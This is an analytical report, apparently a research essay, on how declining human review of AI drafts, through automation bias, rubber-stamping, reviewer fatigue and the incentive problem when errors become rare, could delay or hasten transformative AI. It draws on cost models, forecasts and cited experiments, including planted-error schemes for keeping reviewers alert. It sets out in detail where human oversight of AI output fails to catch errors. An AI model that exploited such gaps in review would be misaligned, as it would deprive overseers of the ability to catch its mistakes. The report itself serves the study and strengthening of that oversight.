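# Does Worsening Human Review of AI Work Delay or Hasten Transformative AI?

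## Milestones, reliability and what human review adds

Human review of AI work means that a person looks at what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. For example, when a company buys parts, a language model might draft the contract clause that limits how much the supplier must pay if the parts fail. A lawyer then reads the draft, changes it if needed, and signs it off. Programmers do much the same when they review and approve a change proposed by a coding agent.

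Human review of AI drafts tends to weaken as the drafts pile up. A lawyer who reviews five clauses a day can check each one against the deal it belongs to, but with two hundred she will skim. After a month of clean drafts she may skim even on a quiet day, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves (automation bias). Weaker review could plausibly either delay or hasten transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

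On the delay reading, the company could use a model that botched one clause in five as long as the lawyer caught the bad ones. When she stops catching them, the company has to put people back on the drafting or wait longer for a model that almost never botches a clause. The same goes for any other work that AI can't yet do reliably, so the milestones come later.

On the hastening reading, the company goes ahead because it has the lawyer's signature, which doesn't show whether the lawyer spent twenty minutes on the clause or twenty seconds. Rubber-stamping, which means approving an output with too little examination to find its errors, is also fast, so human review no longer limits the volume of work. AI takes over more work sooner, and the bad clauses go unnoticed until some parts fail and somebody reads them.

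Whether worse review delays or hastens transformative AI depends mainly on what the company does once review has gone bad. It causes delay only if somebody notices that the check has stopped working and cares enough to hold back. Progress speeds up only if the company misses the failure or finds that the errors mostly affect someone else.

### What the reviewer adds

Two numbers describe the lawyer's contribution. Reliability, p, is the probability that a clause is correct before anyone checks it. The detection rate, d, is the probability that she catches a clause that is wrong. Assume for now that she looks at every clause, that she properly repairs each error she finds, and that she never breaks a clause that was fine. An error then reaches the signed contract only if the model makes it and she misses it:

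share of final output that is right = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d)

Suppose p = 0.80 and the model drafts a thousand clauses, 200 of them wrong. With d = 0.90, the reviewer finds 180 of the bad clauses and misses 20, so the final share of correct clauses is 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.98. With d = 0.30, she finds only 60 and misses 140, so the share falls to 0.86. The company's contracts then contain seven times as many bad clauses, even though the model is as good as before.

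This is the sense in which review substitutes for reliability, and the exchange rate between them is steep. Fix the final share at 0.98 and work out how good the model has to be:

required p = 1 − 0.02 / (1 − d)

A reviewer with d = 0.90 lets the company use a model with p = 0.80. At d = 0.60 the model needs p = 0.95, at d = 0.30 about 0.97, and with no reviewer 0.98. For this purpose, the reviewer loses most of her value when detection falls from 0.90 to 0.60, because the error rate that the company can tolerate in the model drops from 20% to 5%. A further fall in detection to zero lowers it only from 5% to 2%.

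Review coverage is the share of outputs that a person looks at before use, and multiplying it by d gives the effective detection rate. If the lawyer reads half the clauses at her old standard and accepts the rest unread, the effective detection rate is 0.45 and the final share is 0.89. This is better than skimming every clause with a detection rate of 0.30. However, it looks worse because half the clauses have no reviewer, which is one reason to expect organisations to prefer skimming.

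The formula makes review look easier than it is in practice, because it treats all errors as equally easy to spot. The errors that survive a reading are presumably those that look right, and some of them will be expensive. The formula also leaves out prices, and whether 0.86 is good enough depends on what a bad clause costs compared with paying a lawyer to write a good one.

Still, the trade-off between checking and reliability may explain much about which AI products took off first. In the theoretical paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the first widely adopted systems clustered in chat, images and short bursts of code, where people can verify an output in seconds. A model can be wrong quite often in these uses and still be worth having. They offer this to explain a familiar pattern but don't test it against rival explanations, such as the fact that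 chat and images were what early models could do.

### Four kinds of milestone

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect, which can be dated in more than one way. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) notes that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting report set the threshold at an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's. That leaves open what evidence would show that AI had reached the threshold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains more broadly that people who discuss AI timelines are talking about different things.

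The contract example has at least four milestones, each with its own date. A capability milestone is the day AI can do a task, such as writing the clause as well as the lawyer, whether or not anyone uses it. A use milestone is the day people have handed over a given amount of work to AI, such as half of all new clauses. A measured-output milestone depends on recorded output, such as GDP growth or an AI company's revenue. A realised-gain milestone depends on the value of output after subtracting the cost of its errors, so a clause that later loses the company a lawsuit counts against the total.

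Most of the well-known forecasts are for capability milestones. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and added "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents were asked about the full automation of labour, which had the same "unaided" and "better and more cheaply" criteria but applied them to occupations instead of tasks. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2116.

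The next round, with answers from December 2024, produced 2042 and 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Another difference in phrasing also affected the answers. The even-odds date for machine intelligence was 17 years off when people named a year for a given probability, and 34 years off when they named a probability for a given year. Wording effects that large would hide a shift of a few years due to worse review, so the surveys are more useful for their definitions.

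This milestone requires machines to do the work unaided. A model with p = 0.80 and a diligent lawyer checking its work together reach 0.98, which may well be better than the lawyer manages alone, but the result doesn't count because it depends on her review. So d has no direct bearing on the date. Worse human review would change it only by changing the pace of AI research.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, used an older definition of the same term, under which the machine had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition has no condition about working unaided or about cost. A typical junior lawyer has a partner who reads her drafts, so one could fairly argue that a model whose drafts are read by the same partner also qualifies. In that case, the date of the milestone does depend on how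 well the partner reviews the drafts.

The AI Futures Project built its forecasts around a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. The 2025 version defines this as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, it must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without any AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead defines the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept that definition. It is still a capability milestone, since the company can have this preference without laying anyone off. But the preference depends on everything the company cares about, including bugs.

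The Automated Coder also leaves some human reviewers, because a company without software engineers still has researchers who can tell when an experiment's results are nonsense. At the group's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, those researchers are no longer needed either. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. They expect it in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

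| Milestone | Reliability | Cost | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues | No figure; implied by "better" | "More cheaply" than workers | None ("unaided") |
| High-level machine intelligence, Müller and Bostrom | "At least as well as a typical human" | No mention | No mention |
| Automated Coder, AI Futures Project | No figure; implied by productivity | 5% of the company's computing power | No human coders; researchers stay |
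| Superhuman AI Researcher, AI Futures Project | No figure; research judgement to match the top human | 1% of computing power, plus 5% for coding | No human researchers |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs), AI Futures Project | At least as good as top experts | Any tenth of the jobs on half of US AI computing power | None ("fully automate") |

None of these wordings specifies an error rate. The standard for reliability is human performance, so a machine qualifies if it does better than people, whatever its own error rate.

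Use milestones get much less attention. Grace and colleagues told respondents to leave adoption out, and the AI Futures Project's milestones are about what an AI could replace. A workable use milestone is easy to make up, such as half of new commercial contracts containing a clause that AI drafted. Neither p nor d appears in it, because a clause counts whether the lawyer read it closely or rubber-stamped it.

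Definitions based on measured output are firmer. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a sceptical essay, judges transformative AI by its "observed economic impact", particularly on productivity growth. Its benchmark is the record of the world's frontier economy, where trend growth in GDP per person has never exceeded 3% a year, through steam, electricity and computers. This test is demanding because slow sectors hold back fast ones. In the essay's toy economy of writing and construction, making writing a hundred times faster may only double the economy, since people still want buildings. The definition sets no requirements for reliability, cost or human help, though the essay predicts that areas where reliability is essential will remain unaffected for some time.

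Revenue is another possible milestone. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated the leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It admitted that this was somewhat silly and that nobody knows what level of revenue would count as general AI. Revenue is also a poor measure of how well an economy reviews AI work, because a customer pays the same for a wrong clause as for a right one until somebody finds the mistake.

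Realised gain is presumably what most people care about, but it has the weakest definition. Catalini and colleagues come closest to defining it by separating nominal output from the utility that people actually get from it. They call work "counterfeit utility" when it satisfies the metrics but violates what its users wanted. They don't set a threshold or forecast a date.

Their paper contains both readings, which are compatible because each applies to a different milestone. It argues that realised value can't grow past society's capacity to verify, which supports the delay reading. It also argues that firms will find it privately rational to deploy unverified systems, so measured activity rises while hidden debt accumulates, which supports the hastening reading. The model is theoretical, though, and whether firms behave this way is an empirical question.

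### What forecasters assume about checking

Anyone who forecasts when AI will take over a piece of work has to choose the level of p at which the handover makes sense, and that choice depends on a guess about d. A forecaster who believes that checking is cheap and catches 90% of errors can date the contract milestone at p = 0.80, while one who believes that reviewers catch 30% has to wait for p = 0.97. The error rate must fall from 20% to just under 3% between those two levels, which is slightly less than three halvings. That takes 2.8 years if the error rate halves every year, or 11 months if it halves every four months. People who expect very fast progress can therefore fully accept that worse review delays transformative AI and still barely change their dates.

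Published forecasts rarely put a number on d, but their other parameters can imply an assumption about it. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project revised one of the conditions he sets for the Automated Coder. He had required AI to succeed at 80% of coding tasks that take a person three years, and he shortened that to one year. The success rate is the same as in the contract example (p = 0.80), but each failure is now a year's worth of work. A scoring program finds the failures on a benchmark, whereas in a company somebody has to find them. Naam similarly complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

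Kokotajlo uses his figure to calibrate a trend line, not to claim that an Automated Coder would fail at a fifth of its job. By August, he and his co-authors had called the unclear link between task length and the milestone a huge weakness of the method. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put it at about 2 at the time and guessed that 20 would correspond to the Automated Coder. In the same *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would become the bottleneck. He added that such problems have already limited uplift, so the trend should reflect them unless epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill.

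That seems right, but uplift has its own weakness related to review. It measures speed, and engineers spend part of their time reading what the model wrote. An engineer who stops reading works faster immediately, so measured uplift rises even though the model hasn't changed.

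## How human review gets worse

Human review of AI work can get worse in four ways. The table shows each for the lawyer in the contract example, who used to read all thousand clauses and catch 90% of the bad ones.

| What changes | Example | What the company notices |
|---|---|---|
| Lower detection rate | She spends as long on each clause but now catches only 60% of the bad ones | Fewer corrections |
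| Lower coverage | She reads half the clauses, and the rest go out unread | Clauses without a signature |
| Less time per item | She signs each clause after two minutes instead of twenty | Faster turnaround |
| Wrong belief about detection | The company still counts on 90% when the true figure is 30% | Nothing, until a clause fails |

Less time per item tends to lower the detection rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

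The wrong belief is the most awkward of these problems because the company's own records can seem to support it. Naito points out that an institution observes only the errors its reviewers catch. In the contract example, skimming cut the lawyer's corrections from 180 to 60, which looks like an improvement in the model. The company would also have seen 60 corrections if a better model had botched only 67 clauses and the lawyer had still caught 90% of them. Then 7 bad clauses would have reached the signed contracts, instead of the actual 140.

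If the lawyer draws the same conclusion from her own corrections, she has a reason to read even less. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide their limited time between doing each project well and finishing more projects. Workers get more done as the AI improves if they judge it correctly, but those who overrate it cut their effort too much, so over some range a more capable AI lowers the combined output of worker and AI. This result is theoretical, and how much people overrate AI in practice will vary a lot between jobs.

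A company can respond to worse review by hiring more lawyers or ordering fewer drafts, but it has no reason to do either if it believes its detection rate hasn't fallen.

### When drafts outnumber reviewers

The simplest cause of worse review is volume. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of drafts that get a check when reviewers are scarce:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

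Here m is the share of checking that a machine can do mechanically, such as confirming that a clause cites the right order number. G is the number of drafts, κ is the reviewer time each draft needs, and V is the reviewer time available. In Gan's example, machines handle a fifth of the checking and reviewers have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of drafts doubles, the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If machines can do all the checking, the share stays at 1 however many drafts arrive.

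The formula describes coverage, not how many errors get through. It also holds κ fixed, although κ is probably the first thing to change under pressure. In the example, the reviewers could cover every draft by spending half as long on each, or a quarter as long once the volume has doubled.

Something like this may have happened at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that Gan examines. Reviews have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but since 2022 they have become shorter and reviewers have become less confident in them. A shorter review isn't necessarily worse, so this evidence is only suggestive.

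Hiring more reviewers helps less than one might expect if the volume of work keeps compounding. Naito shows that a review load growing by a fixed percentage each year always overtakes a capacity growing by a fixed amount. If the load grows by 30% a year, starting with twice as many reviewers delays that point by about 2.6 years. The argument applies to institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and journals. A hospital's caseload doesn't grow just because its AI got faster, and a company chooses how many contract clauses to generate, so its reviewers fall behind only if someone there decides to allow it.

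### Why reviewers with enough time still miss errors

Even a lawyer with plenty of time will miss more errors as the day goes on. Norman Mackworth studied this kind of decline for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. His subjects watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial, which stood in for a radar display, and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, shows three early curves from different laboratories, in which detection rates started between 67% and 85% and ended roughly 10 to 20 percentage points lower.

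Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, they may need to be surer before they report one, or they may have stopped looking. The remedies are better established. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention did nothing, so reminding reviewers of AI work to be careful may not help either.

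However, a double step is gone in a moment, while a lawyer can look at a clause for as long as necessary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists, who can take as long as they like over an X-ray. But when things are rare, people miss them even if they stay in view.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task in which they varied only how often a bag contained a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In the terms of the contract example, d fell from 0.93 to 0.70 because targets were rarer.

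Even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss more targets when targets are rare, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up on each search sooner. In real screening, radiologists have missed as many as 30% of targets and baggage screeners as many as 95% (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*), though rarity is surely not the only reason.

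Still, rarer errors don't by themselves make the final output worse. In a thousand bags, Wolfe's subjects would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first condition and 3 of 10 in the second. Similarly, if the model's error rate on contracts drops from 10% to 1%, a lawyer who used to catch 90% of the errors could catch none, and the finished contracts would have no more errors than before. But the reviewer contributes less when errors are rare, which weakens the case for paying her.

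Unlike Wolfe's subjects, a reviewer of AI work is given a suggested answer, usually a fluent one. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included training in evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

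The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with unaltered advice also put the right diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases against 76.1%. The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases without them, the gap in the other three must have been about 28 points.

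One weakness of the trial is that it had no group working without AI. Even a physician who caught every planted error would have lacked the good advice that the other group received, so the lack of that advice, rather than automation bias, could explain part of the gap between the groups.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to measuring d. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms next to suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, readers at every experience level gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

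These results may exaggerate the problem in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's crowdwork platform, where workers earn more by hurrying. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. When experts did show some bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. The Pakistani physicians were experts, but their patients were fictitious, so their trial shows that training doesn't remove automation bias but not how large the bias is when a real patient's life is at risk.

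People may also review better if they commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Participants did this in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of people from the United States Military Academy and the general public. It counted automation bias only when somebody switched to a wrong suggestion, and found rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples. But answering first means doing the whole task, which removes most of what the company saves by using AI.

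Reviewers can apparently put too little effort into checking an AI's work even when they don't trust it too much. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but still put in less effort when the AI was confident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work.

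### The price of looking for rare errors

If reviewers put in too little effort, a company can try paying them for more. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets more expensive as AI gets better, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the lawyer earns a bonus b for every clause that is right in the end. She chooses how much effort e to put in. Effort raises her detection rate d(e) but costs her c(e) in time and tedium. Her expected gain per clause is:

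b × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d(e))] − c(e)

A little more effort improves her chance of the bonus only if the clause was wrong to begin with, which happens with probability 1 − p. She therefore adds effort until the extra bonus she can expect just equals the extra cost:

b(1 − p)d′(e) = c′(e)

Here d′(e) is the extra detection from a little more effort and c′(e) is its extra cost. To keep her effort the same, the company has to keep b(1 − p) constant, so the bonus must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − p). Cutting the model's errors from 10% to 1% multiplies the required bonus by ten. The company also pays this bonus on nearly every clause, since nearly every clause is right.

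*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses a simple illustration in which the detection rate is d(e) = e and the cost of effort is c(e) = e²/2. If the company keeps the bonus b fixed, the lawyer's detection rate is then b(1 − p). The table starts from a bonus of 9, in the same units as the cost of effort, which gives d = 0.90 when the model gets one clause in ten wrong.

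| Clauses the model gets wrong | d with the bonus fixed at 9 | Final clauses that are wrong | Bonus needed to keep d at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.0% | 9 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 2.8% | 18 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 1.6% | 45 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.9% | 90 |

In this illustration, halving the model's error rate nearly triples the errors in the signed contracts. The model's error rate has to fall from 10% to about 1.1% before the contracts are as good as they were at the start. So when review depends on incentives, the final output can get worse as the AI improves, which didn't happen from rarity alone in Wolfe's experiment.

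The figures depend on the assumed curves. If the first minute of reading finds most of the errors, detection will fall less than it does in the table. Most lawyers also don't earn a bonus per clause, so b has to stand for whatever else depends on being right, such as a promotion or a good reputation. Neither change should reverse the direction of the effect.

Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on whether final outputs are correct has the same problem. If the payment rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, its expected cost grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus the lawyer gets only if a whole batch is clean, might cost less. The proven lower bound on their cost is smaller, and for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of one divided by the error rate. That bound only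 doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. It still rises without limit as errors vanish, but a company with a well-designed scheme might not notice the increase for quite a while.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes several options for a company facing this cost. The company may delay adoption, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because people stay alert when reviewing its work. The first option fits the view that worsening review delays transformative AI, and the second fits the view that it speeds up transformative AI.

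The way out that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors. The company replaces a fraction ρ of the model's drafts with wrong ones, whose correct versions it already knows, and pays the bonus only when the lawyer fixes one of these. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the condition for her effort becomes:

ρ × b × d′(e) = c′(e)

The reviewer's incentive to read carefully no longer depends on the model's reliability. She can't tell in advance which clauses contain planted errors, so she has to read all of them with the same care. With the illustrative curves, planting errors in 5% of clauses and paying her 18 for each one she catches keeps d at 0.90 however good the model gets. This costs the company about 0.8 per clause on average, plus the expense of making the errors. Getting the same d with a bonus for correct output would cost nearly 90 per clause once the model's error rate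 falls to 1%.

### What keeps detection up

The planted-error scheme assumes that reviewers respond to it as the formula predicts. In Yin and colleagues' tests on survey and protein data, the scheme cuts the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70% to 80%, but the reviewers are simulated from the assumed curves.

Evidence from real people is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. Each student did one version with 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T, and another that added 50 trials with feedback. For about half the students, the added trials all contained a T and were scattered among the ordinary ones. For the rest, the added trials came as a block in the middle, and half of them contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the extra trials were included, and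 false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students also took longer to decide that no T was there, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

Most other remedies have done worse. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to remove the effect of rarity, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the effect of rarity. Adding a second reader has had mixed results. Of seven approaches Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these also raised false alarms. In the contract example, a false alarm means the lawyer rewrites a good clause, which takes time and may introduce an error.

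The main limit is that people get better at finding the kind of error the company plants. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. A lawyer who practices on wrong order numbers may get no better at noticing a liability cap that doesn't suit the deal. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

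Sampling does less, because it can correct the company's beliefs about d without giving the reviewer much reason to try harder. Suppose a second lawyer carefully rereads a hundred approved clauses. If the model's reliability is 0.80, she should find about 2 bad ones when the first lawyer's detection rate is 0.90 and about 14 when it is 0.30, which is an obvious difference. At a reliability of 0.99 she should find 0.1 or 0.7 on average, so a hundred clauses will often contain no errors in either case, and the company needs a sample of thousands. Planted errors avoid this problem because the number caught doesn't depend on the model's reliability. If the company plants fifty, the first lawyer should catch about 45 at the higher detection rate and about 15 at the lower.

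Random spot checks are also subject to the incentive problem, and the proof by Yin and colleagues explicitly covers them. When work is nearly perfect, checking a small share of it mostly finds no errors, even if the lawyer never read it.

Accountability can do more than a bonus because a penalty costs the company little when it rarely has to impose one. Yin and colleagues' model leaves penalties out, since payments in it can't fall below zero. A lawyer who could lose her licence over a missed clause has a lot at stake even if she misses one only every few years. But like a bonus, a penalty has to grow as errors become rarer, and somebody has to trace the error to her. If only one missed error in ten is discovered, the penalty must be ten times larger to have the same effect. Accountability should therefore work best where failures surface quickly and can be traced to one person, and it will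 do little for a clause that nobody reads again for five years.

The rarity of a target can also outweigh the motivation to find it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when these carried a higher reward, but frequency had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

Another approach is to tell the reviewer where to look. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and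 the benefit depends on the other models giving ChatGPT's wrong recommendations low ratings.

Planted errors look like the most promising remedy on this evidence, but they work best when a company starts early. Yin and colleagues suggest two sources. The company can alter good drafts, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the model's own. It can also reuse real mistakes that its reviewers corrected, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary work. But if its reviewers stopped catching errors a year ago, it has no recent mistakes to reuse.

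## When worse review raises or lowers the bar for using AI

Reviewers who read less of the AI's work cost a company less but miss more errors. The savings lower the break-even reliability, which is the lowest p at which handing a task to AI costs the user less than having a person do it. The missed errors raise it, so worse review can move it in either direction.

### A small cost model

The following model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a clause costs the company h = 100 when a lawyer writes it. An AI draft costs a = 2, and the lawyer's review of it costs v. When she catches an error, she rewrites the clause, which costs r = 100. When she misses one, the company loses L = 1,000. For now, assume that lawyers make no errors in the clauses they write.

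The company pays a and v on every draft. With probability 1 − p the draft is wrong, and then there is a further cost of r if the lawyer catches the error or L if she doesn't. The expected cost of a clause is:

a + v + (1 − p) × (dr + (1 − d)L)

AI breaks even when this equals h, which happens at:

p* = 1 − (h − a − v) / (dr + (1 − d)L)

The top of the fraction is what the company saves on each draft before counting errors, and the bottom is the average cost of a wrong draft. With careful review (v = 60, d = 0.9), the company saves 38 per draft and loses 190 on each wrong one, so it can tolerate one wrong draft in five.

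The table gives p* for four kinds of review. In the last column, the company bears only a fifth of the loss from an uncaught error, so it counts L as 200. Its insurer and customers bear the other 800.

| Kind of review | v | d | p* if the company bears the whole loss | p* if it bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Tired, but as slow as before | 60 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
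| Rubber stamp | 5 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a richer model of the same choice, in which a worker decides whether to delegate and how hard to check. In the basic version, the worker's best option is to work by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. A tiny difference in how well someone spots errors can change which option is best for them. Because the worker bears less of the loss than the institution does, some rational workers who are neither biased nor misinformed delegate, check too little and become less valuable to the institution than they were without AI.

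### Who pays for the errors

Review that takes as long as before but catches fewer errors raises the bar for using AI. The company still saves 38 per draft, but a wrong draft now costs more on average. The only exception is work where an uncaught error costs less than a repair, and the company shouldn't pay to review that work at all.

Rubber-stamping also makes review cheaper, which raises the saving per draft from 38 to 93. The average cost of a wrong draft rises from 190 to 820 if the company bears the whole loss, but only from 110 to 180 if it bears a fifth. The bar for using AI therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.89 in the first case and falls from 0.65 to 0.48 in the second. It stays the same if the company bears about 36% of the loss.

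At p = 0.48, a rubber-stamped clause costs the second company 100, the same as one a lawyer wrote, but it also costs other people about 331 on average. Once their losses are included, using AI this way isn't worthwhile until p reaches 0.89. The company can therefore pass a use milestone long before there is any realised gain.

However, it isn't obvious why a company that bears a fifth of the loss would have reviewed carefully to begin with. Review pays for itself only if:

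v < (1 − p) × d × (L − r)

The right-hand side is the expected saving from catching errors. With L = 200 and d = 0.9, it is 90 × (1 − p), which exceeds 60 only if p is below a third. At that level AI isn't worth using anyway, so this company reviews carefully only if a regulator, a professional body or a customer requires it to. The fall from 0.65 to 0.48 therefore happens when the company no longer has to review the work and only has to sign it.

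The last row of the table shows a limit on how much delay bad review can cause. A company with ineffective reviewers can stop paying them and use the drafts unread once p reaches 0.90, so it has no reason to wait for 0.93. The limit doesn't apply if the law requires a full-length review, and it matters less when errors are more expensive. If an uncaught error costs 10,000, the bar is 0.965 with careful review and 0.990 with none, so going from careful review to none requires the AI's error rate to fall by a factor of about three and a half.

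All of this depends on how long careful review takes, and the little available evidence points to quite different figures. Huang and colleagues fit their model to data on a clinician who read 38 X-ray cases. They infer that checking the AI's reading took 106.7 units of time, or 62% of the 172.5 needed to read the case without AI. This is close to the 60 in the table, but the inferred detection rate was only 0.093, so this clinician resembles the tired reviewer more than the careful one.

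Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, found review much cheaper. Their OpenAI benchmark consists of work tasks from 44 occupations. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt, or $361 and $86 at typical wages. *GDPval* also calculates the cost of trying the AI once and redoing the work if the result is unsatisfactory. Its formula matches the one above if reviewers catch every error and a repair costs as much as the original work. Under those assumptions, AI breaks even when about 24% of its attempts are good enough. GPT-4o, whose work beat the expert's 12.5% of the time, made the tasks more expensive, while o4-mini, at 29.1%, made them slightly cheaper.

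If careful review costs 24 instead of 60, the bar with careful review drops to 0.61 for a company that bears the whole loss and 0.33 for one that bears a fifth of it. Rubber-stamping then raises the bar in both cases. Unless the company misjudges how good its review is, worse review hastens use in this model only if careful review was expensive and other people pay for most of the errors.

### A company that misjudges its reviewer

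Suppose the lawyer has started to rubber-stamp drafts, but the company still believes that she catches 90% of errors. It knows that review costs 5 and thinks a wrong draft costs 190 on average, so it starts using AI at p = 0.51. A wrong draft really costs 820, so the average clause costs about 408 instead of 100. A false belief about d can therefore make a company start using AI sooner even when, as here, it bears the whole loss itself.

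Nearly two in five clauses would contain an uncaught error. If errors surfaced within weeks, the company could hardly overlook that many. The mistake can last only where errors take much longer to surface, as they often do with contracts.

Underrating the lawyer does much less damage. If she catches 90% of errors and the company thinks she catches half, it may hold off until unread drafts become worthwhile at 0.90. By then it is forgoing about 19 per clause, while the overconfident company loses 308. Qi and Wang find a similar asymmetry in beliefs about the AI itself. Underrating it only slows the gains from a better model, but overrating it can reverse them.

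A company may not know p either. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) includes an experiment on difficult questions in which the AI released an answer once a verifier's confidence in it reached 0.90. With one round allowed, the AI answered 31.71% of the questions itself and got 13.46% of those wrong. With a second round, it answered 62.87% and got 14.44% of those wrong. In the cost model, a company that used the verifier's 0.90 as p would expect an unreviewed answer to cost 102, but at the first round's error rate it would cost about 137.

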